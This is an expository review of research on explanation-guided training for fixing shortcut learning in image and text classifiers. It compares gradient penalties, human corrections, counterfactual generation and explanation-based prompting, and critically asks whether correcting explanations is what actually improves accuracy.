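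On the small coloured images, the second network learned the top-row rule and the third did no better than chance. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored normal accuracy, but some networks were using the swatches again by the last repetition. On Iris-Cancer, later networks did worse in training but better on the test set, which left out the iris data. Test accuracy on the newsgroup posts was unstable.

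Training on the labels alone always produced the corner rule, even when the network was restarted from different random seeds. Using the explanation to mask the largest gradients produced the alternative rule. Someone still has to choose which network to deploy, either by recognising the sensible rule or by testing the candidates on data without the shortcut.

### Corrections from a person in the loop

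Explanatory interactive learning collects the annotations while the model is learning. In the version by Schramowski and colleagues, the program picks an example, predicts its label and shows an explanation. A person corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, she marks that part. The program then retrains the model before picking the next example.

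The program can use her marks as a mask for the gradient penalty, or turn them into counterexamples. A counterexample is a copy of the original with the same label but with the marked part randomised or replaced. If the swatch on a picture of a shoe varies at random while the label remains "shoe", the swatch stops predicting the label. Counterexamples work with any model, including those without gradients.

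Schramowski and colleagues tested both approaches on pictures of clothing with misleading swatches. The uncorrected network classified 48% of test images correctly. Adding one counterexample for each training image raised this to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%, the same as the gradient penalty. A program simulated the person and marked every irrelevant part correctly, so the experiment shows what perfect corrections can achieve but not how often people would provide them. A developer who knew where the swatches were could also have randomised them from the start and produced much the same training set.

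Their most realistic case was a network that detected a leaf disease in sugar beet from images that record many wavelengths of light. Its 99% accuracy made the researchers suspicious, and its attribution maps showed that it was using the gel under the leaves. When they penalised reliance on the background, accuracy on the original kind of image fell to 95%. They then filled the background of the test images with the average of all the pixels in the training images. The uncorrected network scored 50%, no better than guessing, and the corrected one scored 82%. When they used the average of only the background pixels, the uncorrected network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%.

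On ordinary photographs of five kinds of object, the correction lowered test accuracy from 78% to 73%. The uncorrected network had been recognising horses partly by a source tag in the corner of the picture. If the test photographs carried the same tags, a successful correction would lower accuracy somewhat, but so would one that damaged the network. Testing on untagged photographs of horses would distinguish the two.

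### Corrections to concepts

A mask can't isolate a shortcut that occupies the same pixels as the legitimate feature. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) gives an example in which each digit has its own colour in training but not in the test. An ordinary network scored 100% in training and 23% on the test. When the network labelled a zero as a nine, the attribution map highlighted the digit, which was the correct region, but couldn't show that the network was using the digit's colour rather than its shape.

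They built a larger test from computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Every scene in one of the three classes contained a large cube and a large cylinder, and in training the large cube was always grey. They compared an ordinary image network with a two-part model that first lists each object's shape, size, colour and material, then predicts the class from the list. Corrections marked the relevant objects in the image for the ordinary network and the relevant properties in the list for the two-part model.

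| Model | Validation (cube always grey) | Test (cube any colour) |
|---|---|---|
| Image network | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Image network, objects marked | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Two-part model | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| Two-part model, properties marked | 100.0% | 91.3% |

Marking the right objects barely helped, because the network already focused on the cube. Marking properties raised accuracy by almost 10 points, but those marks contained the true definition of each class. A short program with the same definitions could classify the scenes from their lists of objects without any training, so the result shows that the model can learn the definitions when someone supplies them.

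Stammer and colleagues also tried a single rule that a person might plausibly give, that the colour grey should never matter. Accuracy on the class with the grey cube rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The classes were the same size, so if the overall figure is their average, accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. Whether the rule counts as a repair depends on how much accuracy a developer will give up on those two classes.

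### Teaching the right reason instead of penalising the wrong one

The gradient penalty may help little when there is no obvious shortcut to remove. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) trained image classifiers on small datasets and found that the penalty rarely did better than labels alone. They suggest two reasons: attributions may be a poor guide to what a model is using, and the two parts of the objective can push the parameters in opposite directions, so that the network learns slowly or settles on a bad solution.

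In this alternative, a person highlights a part of each image that is enough to justify the label, such as the beak for two bird species that look nearly identical. Training alternates between ordinary training on the labels and a step in which the network processes each image twice, once in full and once with everything except the highlighted part blanked out. In that second step, a small extra layer learns to make the internal features of the full image resemble those of the blanked one.

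Tao and Shokri trained networks on simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones, then tested them on plain triangles and circles. With 50 training images, accuracy was 58.7% for labels alone, 61.6% for the gradient penalty and 77.2% for their method. With 1,000 images, it was 84.6%, 82.2% and 91.6%. When only a tenth of the 1,000 images were foxes, all three scored between 82% and 84%. Networks trained with their method made the same predictions as each other on 93% of test images, compared with 56% for networks trained on 50 images with labels alone.

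The "explanations" here are people's reasons for the labels. The method never computes an attribution, so these gains don't come from explaining a model. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because on the drawings Tao and Shokri tried three learning rates for each of its two steps but used a fixed rate for the other methods. They also had no baseline that used the same annotations by simply adding the highlighted parts as extra labelled images.

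They estimate that training with labels alone takes at least three times as many images to reach the same accuracy, and sometimes ten times. On Amazon's labelling service, a label costs 1.2 cents and drawing a box costs 3.6 cents, so an image with both costs as much as four labels. At these prices, drawing boxes is worth paying for if it cuts the number of images needed by more than a factor of four, or if more images don't exist, as with a rare disease.

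The results are compatible with those on Decoy MNIST, where one strong shortcut kept the network from learning an easy alternative, and removing the shortcut was enough. With a small dataset, a network can be wrong in many ways, and even after some of them are ruled out, it still has to learn the right rule from very little data.

### Retraining only the last layer

The strongest simple alternative to these methods, deep feature reweighting (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), uses no explanations. It keeps a trained network fixed except for the final layer, which weighs the internal features to choose a class, and retrains that layer on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

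Suppose the first hospital has records for 1,000 patients. The scanner mark doesn't match the diagnosis for about 50 of them, 25 sick and 25 healthy. The developer takes those 50 and adds 25 sick and 25 healthy patients for whom the mark does match. Among these 100 patients, the mark matches the diagnosis half the time, and the lung sign still matches it 80% of the time. Refitting the weights gives the mark a weight near zero, as the gradient penalty does.

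The method requires the network to have already learned the legitimate feature along with the shortcut, as it evidently had for the photographs of birds on land and water, where the method worked well. Someone must also know about the shortcut and record which images contain it, and an explanation could help with that. Finally, the method needs enough exceptions. The hospital model has two weights to fit, but the last layer of an image network may have hundreds of inputs, and 100 patients are too few to set their weights reliably.

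### Counterfactual images checked by a teacher

When exceptions are scarce, a developer can generate them. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) does this with counterfactual explanations, using a method called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). An image generator changes a picture just enough to flip the classifier's decision. A teacher, either a person or another model, judges whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If it hasn't, the developer adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label and retrains the classifier.

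Suppose a classifier for blond hair was trained on data with very few blond men. The generator may change an image of a blond woman into one of a blond man to make the classifier output "not blond". The teacher recognizes that the hair is still blond, and the image is added to the training set, which had few such examples. This works even if nobody knew beforehand that the classifier was using gender.

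Bender and colleagues tested this on five datasets, each with a misleading feature that predicts the class. In the first, the brightness of a square determines the class, and the misleading feature is the background. The second and third use portraits. A copyright tag predicts smiling in one, and gender predicts blond hair in the other. In the fourth, the hospital a tissue slide came from predicts cancer, and in the fifth, the size of a rat's ovarian follicle predicts its stage of development. The table gives the average accuracy over four groups, weighted equally, one for each combination of class and misleading feature. In the first four datasets, 1,000 images were available for the repair.

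| Method | Square | Smiling | Blond | Tissue | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Generated images not aimed at the model's faults | 54.9 | 63.1 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Group DRO | 61.3 | 56.3 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 79.2 |
| Last layer retrained | 52.1 | 53.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| Penalty on the misleading concept | 78.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
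| CFKD | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

CFKD did best on four of the five. Retraining the last layer hardly helped on the first two. The concept penalty, which applies the idea of Ross and colleagues to a direction in the network's activations, did best on the tissue slides. CFKD's lead over last-layer retraining shrank from 6.8 points to 1.6 with a simple classifier on top of a large pretrained network for tissue images.

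The methods received different information. All the repairs except CFKD and the untargeted images had perfect labels for the misleading feature. CFKD had none, but in most experiments its teacher was a network trained on additional data that lacked the shortcut. Anyone who has such a network could deploy it directly. A matched control would give the other methods the teacher's training data or use the teacher to label ordinary images.

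Two further experiments help separate the teacher's contribution from the explanation's. In the first, the teacher answered at random and the classifier became no better than guessing, so the teacher's knowledge was essential. Random answers also add wrong labels, so this test is harsher than leaving the teacher out. The second experiment varied the method for producing counterfactuals. On the tissue slides, three older methods gave between 48.4% and 55.3%, compared with 78.7% for the best method and 55.3% without repair. The explanations therefore mattered too, because poor ones left the teacher little to correct.

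A broader comparison by Delzer and Bender had similar results. Methods based on explanations generally did better than Group DRO and last-layer retraining, and CFKD was the most consistent. The experiments were deliberately hard, with little data and very few exceptions to the shortcut, even in the validation set. Earlier evaluations often had many exceptions available for choosing settings, which may explain why last-layer retraining looked so much better in them.

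Delzer and Bender also tried replacing human labels for the misleading feature with automatic ones, which they produced by grouping similar attribution maps. This worked poorly when the features were complex or the exceptions were very rare. Bender helped develop CFKD, and none of the independent benchmarks that Delzer and Bender knew of included it. In some of those benchmarks, ordinary training matched or beat the leading repair methods.

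### Faster counterfactuals and a shortcut nobody had reported

Generating counterfactuals used to be very slow, at about one every 30 to 50 seconds. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, produce up to 48 a second by editing one feature of a pretrained network's representation and converting the result back into an image. They measure repair by the share of the remaining error that it removes:

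$$\text{Gain} = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{1 - \text{accuracy before}}$$

where accuracy is again the average over groups. On the squares, the gain was 80.1 for their method, 20.8 for Group DRO and 2.0 for last-layer retraining. On photographs of crocodiles and lizards with misleading surroundings, it was 16.3, 5.4 and 0.0, although the last two figures came from an earlier study.

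The teacher also had less work, because each edit follows a known feature and a person can judge that feature once instead of judging every image. On the squares, judging by feature worked as well as judging each image, with gains of 80.1 and 79.2 respectively. On blond hair, the gain fell from 32.7 with separate judgements to 20.9, because some features mixed hair colour with other things, so a single judgement accepted or rejected good and bad images together.

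The same technique can search for shortcuts that nobody has suggested. It ranks the thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder by how often editing each one flips the classifier's decision. As a check, the researchers planted a link between fireboats and jets of water, and the water jet ranked first. After the repair, average accuracy rose from 95.5% to 98.1%, mostly on images without a jet, where a classifier that relied on jets would be expected to fail.

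The ranking revealed that a classifier trained on unaltered photographs to tell freight cars from passenger cars relied on railway tracks, which no one had reported before. People using attribution maps had failed to find unknown shortcuts of this kind. Repairing the classifier raised its average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. But the test set had only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars with tracks, and the original classifier had got one of each wrong. Correcting the freight car error alone would raise the average by 0.9 points, slightly more than the whole improvement.

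## Whether correcting the explanation is what improves accuracy

Explanation constraints have raised accuracy in several experiments where a shortcut stopped working. Researchers usually credit the gain to the model's attributions now falling on the right features. This causal claim has two steps: the constraint makes the model rely less on the shortcut, which in turn makes it more accurate on new data.

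In the two-hospital example, the scanner mark's attribution is its weight times its value, so shrinking the attribution also shrinks the mark's influence. In a deep network, an attribution map only estimates influence, so training can change the map without changing what the model relies on. Accuracy can also rise for other reasons. The annotations might be useful in themselves, or the penalty might make it harder for the network to memorise its training data.

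### Reversing a correlation between training and test

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, initially expected to confirm the usual account. They trained image classifiers on three tasks, each with a shortcut that predicted the wrong label in the test data.

In the synthetic task, the network had to tell whether an image contained one cross or two. Every training image also had a small box in a bottom corner, on the left if there was one cross and on the right if there were two. In the test images the corners were swapped, so a network that used the box would get every image wrong and score an AUC of 0.

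The other two tasks used chest X-rays. In one, the network had to detect an enlarged heart in images from two collections, PadChest and the NIH. PadChest supplied 90% of the patients with the condition in training but only 10% in the test. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the film, where earlier classifiers had relied on the patient's shoulder. In the other task, the network had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the view, meaning whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The masks were boxes that experts had drawn around the signs of pneumonia.

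Viviano and colleagues compared ordinary training with five ways of using the masks:

- *GradMask* penalises gradients outside the mask, using the gradient of the difference between the two class scores.
- *Right for the right reasons* is the explanation constraint of Ross and colleagues, applied to the same region.
- *ActDiff* makes a copy of each image with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, and penalises differences between the network's internal features for the copy and the original.
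- *Adversarial training* uses a second network that learns to tell shuffled copies from originals by their internal features, and trains the classifier to make them indistinguishable.
- *Masked training*, the control, trains on the shuffled copies alone and tests on complete images.

Only GradMask and right for the right reasons use attributions during training. In symbols, ActDiff and GradMask minimise

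$$C + \lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}}) - o(x)\rVert_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad C + \lambda\,\Bigl\lVert (1-m)\,\frac{\partial\,|\hat y_0-\hat y_1|}{\partial x}\Bigr\rVert_2$$

where *C* is the usual classification loss, *o* gives the internal features, *m* is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the two class scores.

To score an attribution map, they took as many of its highest-scoring pixels as the expert's mask contained. If *A* is that set of pixels and *B* is the mask, the overlap is

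$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is known as intersection over union. Since *A* and *B* are the same size, an overlap of 0.40 means that 57% of the top pixels fell inside the mask, and 0.62 means that 77% did. They calculated it for gradients, for integrated gradients (which average the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one) and for occlusion (which blanks out one patch at a time and records how the output changes).

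The table gives averages over ten training runs, with overlap measured by plain gradients. The last two columns are for versions of the tasks in which disease was unrelated to site or view.

| Method | Site: AUC | Site: overlap | View: AUC | View: overlap | No site link: AUC | No view link: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
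| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Right for the right reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

On the site task, GradMask and ActDiff improved both the maps and the AUC, as the usual account predicts, though the AUC gains were about as large as the variation between runs. Masked training had the highest average AUC, but its overlap fell slightly under two of the three attribution methods and rose under the third.

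The results on the view task fit much less well with the idea that correcting the explanation is what improves accuracy. ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but its overlap fell under all three attribution methods. GradMask had the best gradient overlap, but its AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing. That is still an improvement on 0.20, at which the network ranked most pairs of patients in the wrong order, so GradMask may have weakened the shortcut without teaching the network to recognise pneumonia.

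When there was no correlation to remove, no method improved performance meaningfully and several made it worse. On the site task, GradMask raised gradient overlap from 0.48 to 0.55 and AUC by 0.01. Overlap and AUC rose together across runs only on the synthetic task. Even there, the networks trained with masking solved the task while their maps still highlighted the box.

### How much the training settings mattered

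Viviano and colleagues now doubt whether attribution maps can diagnose poor generalisation. Results in their appendix also make it unclear what produced the gains. When they included much smaller penalties in the search for settings, it selected a weight of about one trillionth for ActDiff on the view task, and AUC was 0.71. They suggest that even a tiny penalty may be powerful when the masks are small. A simpler possibility is that the penalty did almost nothing and the gain came from other settings, such as a learning rate nearly 600 times lower than in ordinary training.

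The poor result for "right for the right reasons" is also hard to interpret. On both tasks with a misleading correlation, the search selected the smallest penalty in its range, 0.0001, whereas Ross and colleagues had mostly used about 1,000. The attribution maps barely changed, so the constraint probably had almost no effect.

The validation data supplied new information too. Viviano and colleagues chose their settings on images with the same reversed correlation as the test images, and a developer who doesn't know about the shift may not have such images. When they repeated the experiment with validation images that shared the training correlation, ActDiff scored 0.33 on the view task and ordinary training scored 0.37. ActDiff's penalty weight had changed only from 1.6 to 1, so its earlier success probably depended on using shifted data to decide when to stop training. On the site task,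 masked training (0.78) and GradMask (0.74) still beat ordinary training (0.64).

### Why the map and the accuracy can come apart

A mask can't remove a shortcut that lies inside the area it keeps, as with the digits whose colour gave away their label. The circle in the site task kept most of the chest, so the network could still use any difference in brightness or contrast between the hospitals' images. Some shortcuts, such as the view, have no single location. The view changes the appearance of the lungs, shoulders and torso together, so a network whose attributions have been moved into a box around the pneumonia may still detect the view from the pixels inside that box.

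The map may also not show accurately what the network uses. On the view task, GradMask's overlap rose from 0.10 to 0.17 when measured by gradients, which GradMask uses in training, but stayed at 0.08 when measured by occlusion.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, found a clearer case in text. They trained a language model to judge whether film reviews were positive, and penalised it when its top-layer attention (the weight that layer gives each word) differed from the words marked as reasons for the label. They then measured the chance that each of several attribution methods ranked a marked word above an unmarked one. That chance rose from 0.36 to 0.79 for top-layer attention but only from 0.575 to 0.578 for DecompX, which traces influence through the whole network. Even so, the average F1 score on a separate set of film reviews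 rose from 91.0 to 93.1, partly because fewer training runs turned out badly.

Ferreira and colleagues next forced the model to match the marked words across all its layers. The model then relied more on those words, with DecompX agreement rising to 0.81, but its F1 fell below that of ordinary training on all four sets of unfamiliar reviews. The earlier improvement in accuracy had come without this increased reliance. The study tested one model on one kind of task, and the forced version was extreme, so a moderate increase in reliance might still help.

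Attribution maps can also focus more on the right region without clearly becoming a better guide to what the model relies on. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify three types of brain tumour, with a penalty for attribution maps that don't move with the image when it is flipped or cropped. The share of attribution inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. On three tests that removed or restored the highlighted regions, the new model did better than an ordinarily trained one on one test, worse on another and no differently on the third. Accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.9%, but Akter and colleagues decline to treat this as evidence of improvement.

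### Wrong annotations as a placebo

If a constraint works by directing the model to the right features, directing it to the wrong ones should remove the gain. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this with networks that answer questions about photographs. In their main dataset, the most common answers to each type of question differ between training and test, so a network that guesses from the question alone does badly.

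Ordinary training gave 40.1% accuracy on the test. HINT, a constraint that uses records of where people looked for the answer, raised this to 48.2%. It scored 48.0% when the records were inverted to favour irrelevant regions and 48.1% when they were replaced with random ones. A second method showed the same pattern. The networks trained on the correct regions based their answers on relevant regions somewhat more often, but this made no difference to accuracy.

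Shrestha and colleagues think the penalty works by weakening memorised answers, since HINT also lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84% to 74%. To test this, they dropped the annotations and pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the training questions, which gave an accuracy of 48.9%.

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. It combines an attribution penalty with other uses of the same annotations, such as training on images that contain only the important objects. On questions about computer-generated scenes, with a similar shift in the answers, ordinary training scored 36.8% and VisFIS scored 43.8%. VisFIS fell to 33.3% with random annotations, so the content of the annotations mattered here.

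Better explanations may not have produced the gain. The rank correlation between the network's attributions and the human annotations was lower with VisFIS (0.23) than after ordinary training (0.29). Ying and colleagues argue that agreement with people matters only when the attributions are faithful, meaning they reflect what the network used. Among the most faithful attributions, the network was right about 90% of the time when agreement was highest and about 12.5% of the time when it was lowest. Among the least faithful, agreement was unrelated to accuracy. They acknowledge that this pattern need not be causal. For instance, easy questions could produce both right answers and sensible attributions.

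Newer experiments haven't settled the question. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to match their attribution maps to masks that a second network learned during training. For comparison, they also trained classifiers to match masks from a general-purpose segmentation model, or the brightness of each pixel. Brightness gave higher accuracy than the segmentation masks on all four collections of everyday photographs. On one collection, it gave 86.90%, against 86.91% for the learned masks. Hong and colleagues present these results as support for explanation-based guidance, but the segmentation masks did worse than no guidance on all four collections.

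Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, adjusted an image model's attention to match maps of where people look, and trained a control on the same maps shuffled between images. The correct maps made the model's attention more human-like than the shuffled ones did, but accuracy stayed the same on ordinary, corrupted and unfamiliar photographs. More human-like attention was therefore not enough to raise accuracy, though there may have been nothing to repair, since nobody had identified a shortcut in this model.

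### Do more accurate models have better explanations?

In *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, Jia, Frank and colleagues (2021) compared seven image networks without trying to correct any of them. They measured explanation quality as the chance that a pixel inside the expert's mask has a higher attribution than a pixel outside it. Across the networks, the correlation between accuracy and explanation quality ranged from 0.52 to 0.79, depending on the dataset and the attribution method.

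Seven networks is a small sample, and the result on the bird photographs depends on one of them, AlexNet. It was the oldest network, was only 49.5% accurate, and had the lowest explanation quality under all four attribution methods. Without it, the four correlations, recalculated from the published figures, are 0.15, 0.13, −0.03 and −0.52. The second dataset, photographs with and without a New Zealand tree called the kahikatea, has no such outlier, but the best network classified only six more of the 108 test images correctly than the worst.

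Jia and colleagues also found that accuracy and explanation quality rose together as each network trained. Training could have improved both, so this doesn't show that improving the explanation would improve accuracy.

Their practical proposal doesn't depend on better explanations causing better accuracy. They saved 50 versions of each network during training and chose among them by a weighted mix of accuracy and explanation quality on a small validation set of tree photographs. Explanation quality added information from the experts who outlined the trees. For six of the seven networks, using the best weighting led to a more accurate version than using validation accuracy alone, but the gain was less than one percentage point. They identified the best weighting from the test results, so a developer would probably gain less.

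### A test of the causal claim

A convincing experiment would start from a known shortcut and compare four groups of models with the same tuning effort and validation data. The first group would train with the constraint and correct masks, and the second with the same constraint but masks shuffled between images. The third would use the correct masks without computing attributions, as masked training does, and the fourth would train on labels alone. If correcting the explanation is what improves accuracy, the first group should be the most accurate on new cases.

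The experimenters would also have to measure how much each model relies on the shortcut without the attribution method that the constraint targets, for example by adding the shortcut to other images, as Adebayo and colleagues did. Models whose reliance falls further should gain more accuracy. A constraint that changes only the explanation should not improve accuracy, but one such constraint, on top-layer attention, did so in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment.

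Ying and colleagues came closest to this design when they tested the parts of VisFIS separately on the computer-generated scenes. The attribution penalty alone raised accuracy on the shifted questions from 36.8% to 41.6%, and agreement with the human annotations from 0.29 to 0.37. Training on images that kept only the important objects, which uses the same annotations but no attributions, raised accuracy to 40.9% but lowered agreement to 0.16. In this comparison, at most 0.7 points of accuracy can be credited to correcting the explanation, which is less than the margin of error of about one point in the main results on that test.

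## Feeding explanations back automatically

A person who uses an explanation to repair a model usually adds knowledge that the explanation lacks. Some methods leave the person out and have a program compute the explanation and pass it to a model in a prompt, as an extra input or as a training signal. If accuracy then rises, either new information came from somewhere else or the explanation made existing information easier to use.

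### Written rationales in a prompt

AMPLIFY looks like the most direct counterexample to the argument that explanations can't raise accuracy, because the model that improves keeps the same parameters. It relies on the ability of large language models to pick up a task from a few solved examples in the prompt. Answers often improve when each example includes a rationale, a short text about why the answer is right. People usually write these rationales. Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, generated them from feature attributions in four steps:

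1. Choose a small model to explain. They mostly used GPT-2, with about 125 million parameters, and trained it further on the task. Gradients are expensive to compute for a model a thousand times larger, and companies that sell access to such models often don't provide them.
2. Run the large model on labelled questions and keep the ones it gets wrong. Rank these by how confidently the small model also gets them wrong, meaning its probability for the wrong answer minus its probability for the right one, and take the top few.
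3. For each of these questions, find the five words that contribute most to the small model's score for the *correct* answer.
4. Write a prompt that gives each question, then a sentence built from a template, then the correct answer. For a film review, the sentence would name "great" and "amazing" as important clues that the answer is "positive".

The large model then receives these examples followed by a new question, and typically generates its own key words before answering. The program doesn't compute attributions for the new question.

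Krishna and colleagues tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, including spotting sarcasm, judging what caused an event, detecting logical fallacies and answering commonsense questions. They report improvements of about 10–25% over a wide range of tasks. The table gives average accuracy over all seven tasks.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples only | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Solved examples with reasoning written by people | 58.0% | 62.9% |
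| AMPLIFY, examples chosen at random | 59.3% | 62.0% |
| AMPLIFY, small model without extra training | 62.2% | 65.4% |
| AMPLIFY, full method | 67.2% | 72.7% |

Newer models have long since replaced both, so we can infer little about current models from the size of the gain. The source of the gain is still worth examining.

Much of the gain seems to have come from the choice of examples. When the examples were chosen at random, accuracy was only 1 to 3 points higher than with ordinary prompts, even though the key words were still in the prompt. Choosing the questions that the small model got wrong most confidently added another 8 to 11 points. Choosing the *lowest*-ranked questions worked nearly as well, with accuracy of 65.4% for GPT-3 and 69.8% for GPT-3.5. Random choice may have done so much worse than both ends of the ranking because it drew from all the labelled questions, while the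 ranking contained only questions that the large model had got wrong. Those questions can be found by testing the large model on labelled data, without using explanations.

The quality of the explanations is also doubtful. Before its extra training, GPT-2 answered 7.4% of the commonsense questions correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing. Even after training, it scored 47.2% on the sarcasm task, where guessing gets 50%. Words that push such a model towards the right answer aren't obviously the words that matter. They may still have been useful, because the program used the right answer to select them, and a weak model can associate "amazing" with "positive" even if it can't classify a whole review correctly.

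Comparing against a prompt with the same chosen questions and correct answers, but with random key words or none, would settle this. Krishna and colleagues didn't report that comparison. Some of the tests were also small. The published scores on the sarcasm task are consistent with a test of only 36 questions, in which case GPT-3.5's rise from 75.0% to 91.6% would be six more correct answers.

Key words also helped much less when a task needed several steps of reasoning. AMPLIFY scored 27.4% on a set of arithmetic word problems, compared with 22.7% for solved examples alone and 43.5% for examples with reasoning written by people.

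### Explaining the model to itself

*Self-AMPLIFY* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2024) removed the small model and added a control with random key words. It used language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, which are small enough for a program to compute attributions for the same model that answers the questions. The prompt is otherwise much like AMPLIFY's, with a question, a sentence naming its key words and the correct answer.

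The method was run ten times on the model Mistral-7B with each of four sources of key words. Average accuracy over five sets of questions was 57.7% with one attribution method, 57.5% with another, and 54.6% with random key words, so the content of the explanation added about three percentage points. The advantage was clearest on questions about social situations, where it was roughly four to five points. On the sarcasm task, the results varied too much between runs to show a reliable difference.

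This is better evidence for the explanations than AMPLIFY provides, because both groups had the same kind of prompt and the same correct answers. But the fourth source of key words, which involved no attributions, did just as well, at 57.6%. Bhan and colleagues told the model the correct answer and asked it to name the words that mattered most. A model can do this from its general knowledge of language, whether or not those words influenced its own prediction.

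In a separate single run, the attribution version averaged about 61% on Mistral-7B, compared with about 54% for prompts that had only questions and answers. The best version, which averaged about 65%, gave the model the correct answer, asked it for a justification in ordinary sentences, and used that justification as the rationale. The attribution version's seven-point gain over question-and-answer prompts in this run isn't strictly comparable with its three-point gain over random key words in the ten-run comparison, because the test sets differed. Still, the two gains suggest that part of the benefit comes from having a rationale of any kind. The smallest model tested, with 2 billion parameters, hardly benefited.

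### Important words as an extra input

Both versions of AMPLIFY put correct answers into the prompt. In *Learning by Interpreting*, Tang, Khan and colleagues (2022) tried a purer case, using only the labels that the original model was trained on.

Their method for translation starts with an ordinary trained model. As the model produces each word, it gives every input word a weight, called attention. They record the input word with the most attention for each word produced, then append these words to the input. The French sentence "C'est un stylo ." ("This is a pen.") becomes "C'est un stylo . C'est C'est un stylo .", with one added word for each word or punctuation mark of the English translation. They then train the model further on these longer inputs. For a new sentence, the original model is run first to find the words to add, and the retrained model then translates the longer input.

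They scored translations by BLEU, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely a translation matches a human one. From German to English, the score rose from 29.0 to 30.4 with one type of network and from 29.7 to 31.1 with another. From French to English, it rose from 30.5 to 33.3 with the first type and from 32.9 to 36.3 with the second.

They also tried the method with LIME and SHAP on four tests of language understanding, this time adding only the most important word. SHAP raised the score from 51.4 to 56.2 on the test of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. LIME added 0.3 points on the test of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and SHAP made no difference there.

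The added words contain no new information, since anyone with the model and the sentence could compute them. *Learning by Interpreting* acknowledges this and explains the gain with a small example. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is 1. No weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ can separate the two classes. If the product x₁x₂ is added as a third input, the sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals the label. The product can be computed from x₁ and x₂, but not by a linear model. This is the same idea as usable information, which can increase when data is processed for a model with limited abilities.

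To test whether the content of the explanation mattered, Tang and colleagues replaced a growing share of the added words with random words from the same sentence. The more words they replaced, the smaller the gain. They don't state whether they retrained the model for each level of randomness. If they did, this is good evidence that the content mattered. If they only changed the words at test time, the result would show only that the retrained model had come to depend on the original added words.

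Another explanation is that the added words carry information about the first model's draft. There is one added word for each word of the draft, in the same order, so they reveal the draft's length and much of its word order. The retrained model may have benefited from receiving a rough translation before producing its own. Appending the draft itself would test this. If that worked as well, the useful part would be the first model's prediction, and the attention weights would only be one way of passing it on.

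### A branch that predicts attribution maps

IMPACTX applies a similar idea to images. This is the method in which Apicella and colleagues gave an image classifier a second branch that learns to reproduce attribution maps. Training has two stages. In the first, the developer trains an ordinary classifier and uses SHAP to compute a map for each training image, showing which parts count towards its correct class. In the second, the original feature extractor stays fixed while the new branch and a new final classifier learn by minimising

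$$\mathrm{CE}\bigl(y,\; C(m, z)\bigr) + \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\bigl(r,\; \hat r\bigr)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss for the final classifier C, which receives the original network's features m and a list z of 512 numbers from the new branch. The second term is the average squared difference between the SHAP map r and the map r̂ that the branch reconstructs from z. This term is meant to make z describe which parts of the image matter, so that C can use the description. The branch works from the image alone when the system classifies a new image, so neither SHAP nor the label is needed.

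Accuracy was higher than the original classifier's in all nine combinations of three networks and three sets of photographs. The largest gain was for a network called MobileNet on STL-10, a set with only 5,000 training images, where accuracy rose from 91.07% to 95.79%. The most accurate network gained least on all three sets, rising from 98.76% to 99.00% on STL-10.

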